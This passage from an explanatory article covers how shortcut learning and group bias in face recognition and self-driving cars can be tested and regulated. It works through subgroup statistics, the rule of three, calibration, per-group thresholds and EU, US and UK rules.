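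Later methods further reduce the need for group labels. One retrains the last layer on held-out examples, giving more weight to those with high loss. Another automatically selects a small, better balanced set of examples and, according to the 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues, comes close to the accuracy of last-layer retraining with group labels. Ye and colleagues also suggest using large pretrained models to identify spurious correlations or generate rare examples, but warn that these models may have shortcuts of their own, which their size could make worse.

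The same survey points out that benchmarks check only a few known correlations. A network could stop relying on the background and start relying on another feature that nobody has labelled. Le and colleagues, who studied where networks store shortcuts, concluded in 2025 that existing remedies work only in some cases and rest on incomplete assumptions.

None of these comparisons tested a corrected network in use in a hospital, a police force or a car. Even Delzer and Bender, who tried to imitate realistic conditions, added the spurious correlations to their datasets themselves. Idemia's face recognition software did far better than older police software in the British tests, but those tests measured its errors without examining how the company had trained it, so they cannot show whether any of these methods explains the improvement.

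## How can such failures be caught before they do harm?

Developers can catch many of these failures by measuring errors separately for each group of people and each driving condition, but showing that an error is rare can take thousands of trials per group. They can also design a system not to act on poor or unfamiliar images, though networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Laws and standards now call for some of this testing, but few set a limit on the gap between groups.

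### Testing by group and by condition

Suppose that a car's software misses 165 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test, or 1.65%. These invented figures divide the pedestrians by light and weather:

| Pedestrians missed | Day | Night | Day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heavy rain | 63 of 6,300 (1%) | 54 of 2,700 (2%) | 117 of 9,000 (1.3%) |
| Heavy rain | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
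| All weather | 81 of 7,200 (1.1%) | 84 of 2,800 (3%) | 165 of 10,000 (1.65%) |

The overall miss rates for night and for heavy rain are higher than average, but neither shows that the software misses 30% of pedestrians in heavy rain at night. Combinations of skin color and gender matter too. The Face++ gender classifier did badly on darker-skinned women but rarely erred on darker-skinned men.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which deals with computer-simulated survey respondents, recommends testing combinations of the two or three attributes that matter most to the decision, if the sample is large enough, which it often isn't. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of testing, warns that the number of combinations grows quickly and some groups become very small. For example, three skin tones, two sexes, three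 age bands and three kinds of lighting make 54 groups.

With so many groups, some will look bad by chance. If a system worked equally well for all 54, independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would have a 94% chance of flagging at least one. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it, divides the difference in their rates by its standard error, and applies a Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy that divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 54 groups, a difference counts only if chance would produce one that large in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tests. This prevents most false alarms but makes smaller real gaps easier to miss.

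### The rule of three

If a system errs with probability p on each trial, it completes n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an error rate is about 3/n after n trials without an error. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials per group, or 162,000 for 54 groups. Being 95% sure that all 54 bounds hold at once takes about 7,000 error-free trials per group, or 378,000 in all.

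One error raises the requirement from 3,000 trials to about 4,700, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. A good system can also fail by bad luck. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but repeated searches for the same person are not independent. Idemia's software made no errors in the British tests at a well-chosen threshold, but only 111 of the volunteers described themselves as Black. If we count people instead of searches, up to 2.7% of Black people could still have at least one error in such a test.

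Error rates are also harder to estimate for small groups. A test that finds no errors on 30 people is still compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%, and the usual formulas for uncertainty are less reliable at that size. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and 95.6% for groups of 200.

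*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as unresolved if it is too small to test. It asks testers to publish the size of each group and the smallest difference they could have detected. For example, testers need about 2,300 independent trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. By this standard, the laboratory that called Corsight's software equitable at a threshold of 55 should have reported the question as unresolved.

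### How many miles in heavy rain?

The same reasoning applies to crashes per mile. To show that a car has fewer than one injury crash per million miles in heavy rain, a company needs about three million miles in heavy rain without such a crash. If heavy rain falls on 1% of its miles, it has to drive 300 million miles in total. Fatal crashes are much rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. Showing that a car does better than that in heavy rain would take about 30 billion miles in total.

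By January 2025, Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation. If 1% of those miles were in heavy rain, that would be about 567,000 miles. Even if no injury crashes had occurred in those miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury crash rate in heavy rain would be 5.3 per million miles.

These figures are optimistic, because a thousand miles in one storm are less informative than a thousand miles spread over many storms. A software update can also make earlier miles a poor guide to how the car drives now.

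Companies can learn faster from more common events, such as hard braking or missed detections. They can also test cars on a track with artificial rain of known intensity, where 300 independent runs without missing a dummy pedestrian would put the miss rate in that scenario below 1%. But these tests cover only the hazards that somebody thought to include, and Waymo's worst failure in wet weather involved floodwater.

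### When a system should decline to act

Some failures will get past any test, so it helps if a system can recognise that it is out of its depth. The simplest approach uses the network's own confidence. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Many networks are overconfident, and developers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides a score by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

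confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score/T))

A score of 4 gives a confidence of 98% if T is 1 and 88% if T is 2. Developers choose T using validation data, so the correction works only on similar data.

A well-calibrated model can still rely on a shortcut. The model that used the background to tell cows from camels gave every answer with 95% confidence and was right 95% of the time, so it was perfectly calibrated. When it was shown cows on sand, it was still 95% confident but always wrong. Ignoring low-confidence answers would not have caught this error, or the mislabelled truck in *GSRAIN*'s simulated rain.

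Out-of-distribution detection examines the input instead. The program measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. With one feature x, it could calculate

distance = |x − average| / standard deviation

If the sharpness of clear images averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an image with a sharpness of 30 is 4 standard deviations from the average, and a cut-off of 3 would flag it. Practical detectors combine many features. They may catch a smeared lens but miss a cow on sand, since cows and sand are each familiar on their own.

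Another approach is to run several networks trained from different random starts and treat disagreement among them as a warning. When D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of one network, the copies' accuracy varied most on pixelated images, which suggests that disagreement could help reveal degraded images. Disagreement would not help if every copy had learned the same shortcut.

False alarms limit all these methods. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and its detector wrongly flags 1% of good frames, the system would produce a false alarm about every three seconds. Requiring 15 flagged frames in a row would remove most isolated alarms but delay every real warning by half a second.

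Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility warned drivers too late or not at all in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. A review of crashes can't show how often a timely warning prevented one.

Testers should report what is lost when a system abstains, or declines to act, alongside its errors. In Mansfield's London test, stricter rules for a usable face prevented some false alerts but also lost some correct matches. A system that rejects under-exposed faces may also turn away more dark-skinned people, even if its error rates on the faces it accepts are equal across skin tones.

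A system that abstains also needs a safe alternative. A passport gate can send a traveller to an officer, but a car at 65 mph has to keep driving while it hands over control or finds somewhere to stop. Waymo avoids this problem by suspending service for its whole fleet before a storm.

### A separate match threshold for each group

When a face recognition system gives higher scores to pairs of different people in one group, its operator could set a higher match threshold for that group. This equalises the rates of false matches and missed matches across groups if the group's same-person scores are higher by the same amount. Suppose instead that different-person scores average 0 for white people and 0.5 for Black people, same-person scores average 6 for both, and all the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

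| Threshold | False matches per 100,000, white | False matches per 100,000, Black | Missed matches, white | Missed matches, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 3 | 23 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 for white people, 4.5 for Black people | 3 | 3 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 4.5 for everyone | 0.3 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Separate thresholds equalise the false matches here, but the system then misses true matches almost three times as often for Black people as for white people.

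*Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) argues for a separate threshold for each group because the best threshold differs between groups. With a single threshold, a system advertised as making one false match in 10,000 will not have that rate for everyone. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) warns that scoring each group at its own threshold can make a system look fair when it isn't. A product that will use one threshold in practice should therefore be tested with one, but this does not settle whether operators should use several.

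To use a separate threshold for each race, an operator has to know each person's race. CCTV footage doesn't include that information, so an officer or another program would have to guess, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. People of mixed heritage may fit no category, and the operator would also need a rule for comparing two people from different groups.

The law is a further obstacle. US courts apply their strictest standard of review when a government body classifies people by race, and EU law gives special protection to data on racial origin. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Sorting every face by race at every search would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

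Many people also object in principle to a machine that treats them differently because of their race. Supporters can reply that a single threshold already does so in effect, since Black people have about seven times as many false matches in the first row of the table, and that separate thresholds only correct for this difference. That is a reasonable reply, but the last row of the table weakens it. A stricter threshold for everyone protects Black people from false matches just as well without anyone recording their race, though it causes more missed matches for white people. A more accurate algorithm can avoid most of those extra missed matches, so separate thresholds are hard to justify where one is available.

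### Standards for testing face recognition

In ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standards body ISO (2024) sets out how to test for differences between groups. Testers must write a plan that states the groups, the size of difference that matters, the target sample size and the acceptable chances of a false alarm and a missed difference. They report gaps as differences or ratios. For example, false match rates of 1% and 3% differ by two percentage points, or by a factor of three. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, the standard recommends using the same threshold for all groups.

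The standard covers skin lightness as well as ethnicity, and it advises against inferring a person's group from the face image under test. A distorting lens, for instance, could affect both the inferred group and the match score, creating a spurious correlation between them. The standard excludes gender classification, the subject of *Gender Shades*, and leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. ISO lists the 2024 edition as current but due for revision. The revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, an entry in the register of DIN, the German standards body.

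*Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, summarises NIST's 2025 guidelines on digital identity for US federal systems. They require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate below 5% for most identity checks, and no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. The gaps in false matches that NIST found in 2019 were often tenfold to hundredfold, far above this limit. Compliance is hard to verify, because it takes about 1.3 million independent comparisons within a group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false match rate of 1.25 in 10,000 from a known overall rate of 1 in 10,000.

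### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software that identifies people by their faces but not software that only confirms a claimed identity. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The data must also reflect the place and conditions of use, and the provider must look for likely biases and correct them. These duties directly address under-representation and distribution shift.

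Under Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must state its accuracy (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article sets no minimum figure and does not expressly require accuracy for each group, so a provider might try to comply with an average across groups. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

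None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including face identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that systems for the listed uses that are already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but that those for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

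These duties largely do not apply to self-driving cars, even after 2028. The Act places the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles in a separate list of product laws, to which Articles 10 and 15 do not directly apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, future vehicle rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

### Weather in the approval of self-driving cars

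In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a state permit is the closest thing a driverless taxi service has to approval in advance. California adopted new rules in April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying to deploy cars must first test them for at least 50,000 miles across their intended operating domain (the roads, speeds, weather and times in which they may drive). It must also submit a safety case, which is a documented argument that the cars are safe, and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain.

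The mileage rule for cars sets no minimum for miles in rain. If 1% of the 50,000 miles were in heavy rain, 500 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate in heavy rain was below about one per 170 miles. Most of the evidence about rain therefore has to come from the safety case. For heavy lorries, the rules require 500,000 test miles with a driver "in all conditions" in which the system is meant to operate, and another 500,000 without a driver.

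California also requires applicants for driverless services to report every time a vehicle was immobilised in the previous year, which would include cases where a robotaxi stopped in floodwater without hitting anything. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the state can restrict a fleet to certain weather conditions when public safety requires it.

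Britain's full system for self-driving vehicles is not yet in force. CMS expects it to take effect in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). In June 2026 the government proposed ten safety principles, one of which is that self-driving vehicles should "adapt driving to road and weather conditions" (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation on the principles closed in September.

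The proposed standard is the safety of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the government considers higher than that of an average driver. The government plans to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards and adapt to road conditions. This works better for rain than crash statistics do, because an examiner can watch a car approach standing water without waiting for cars to drive millions of miles in the rain. A draft United Nations regulation uses a similar standard and would require a safety case and monitoring of cars in service. In June, the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

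British ministers will also have to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. Those assessments could reveal a weakness in heavy rain if companies report miles, crashes and stranded cars separately for wet and dry conditions.
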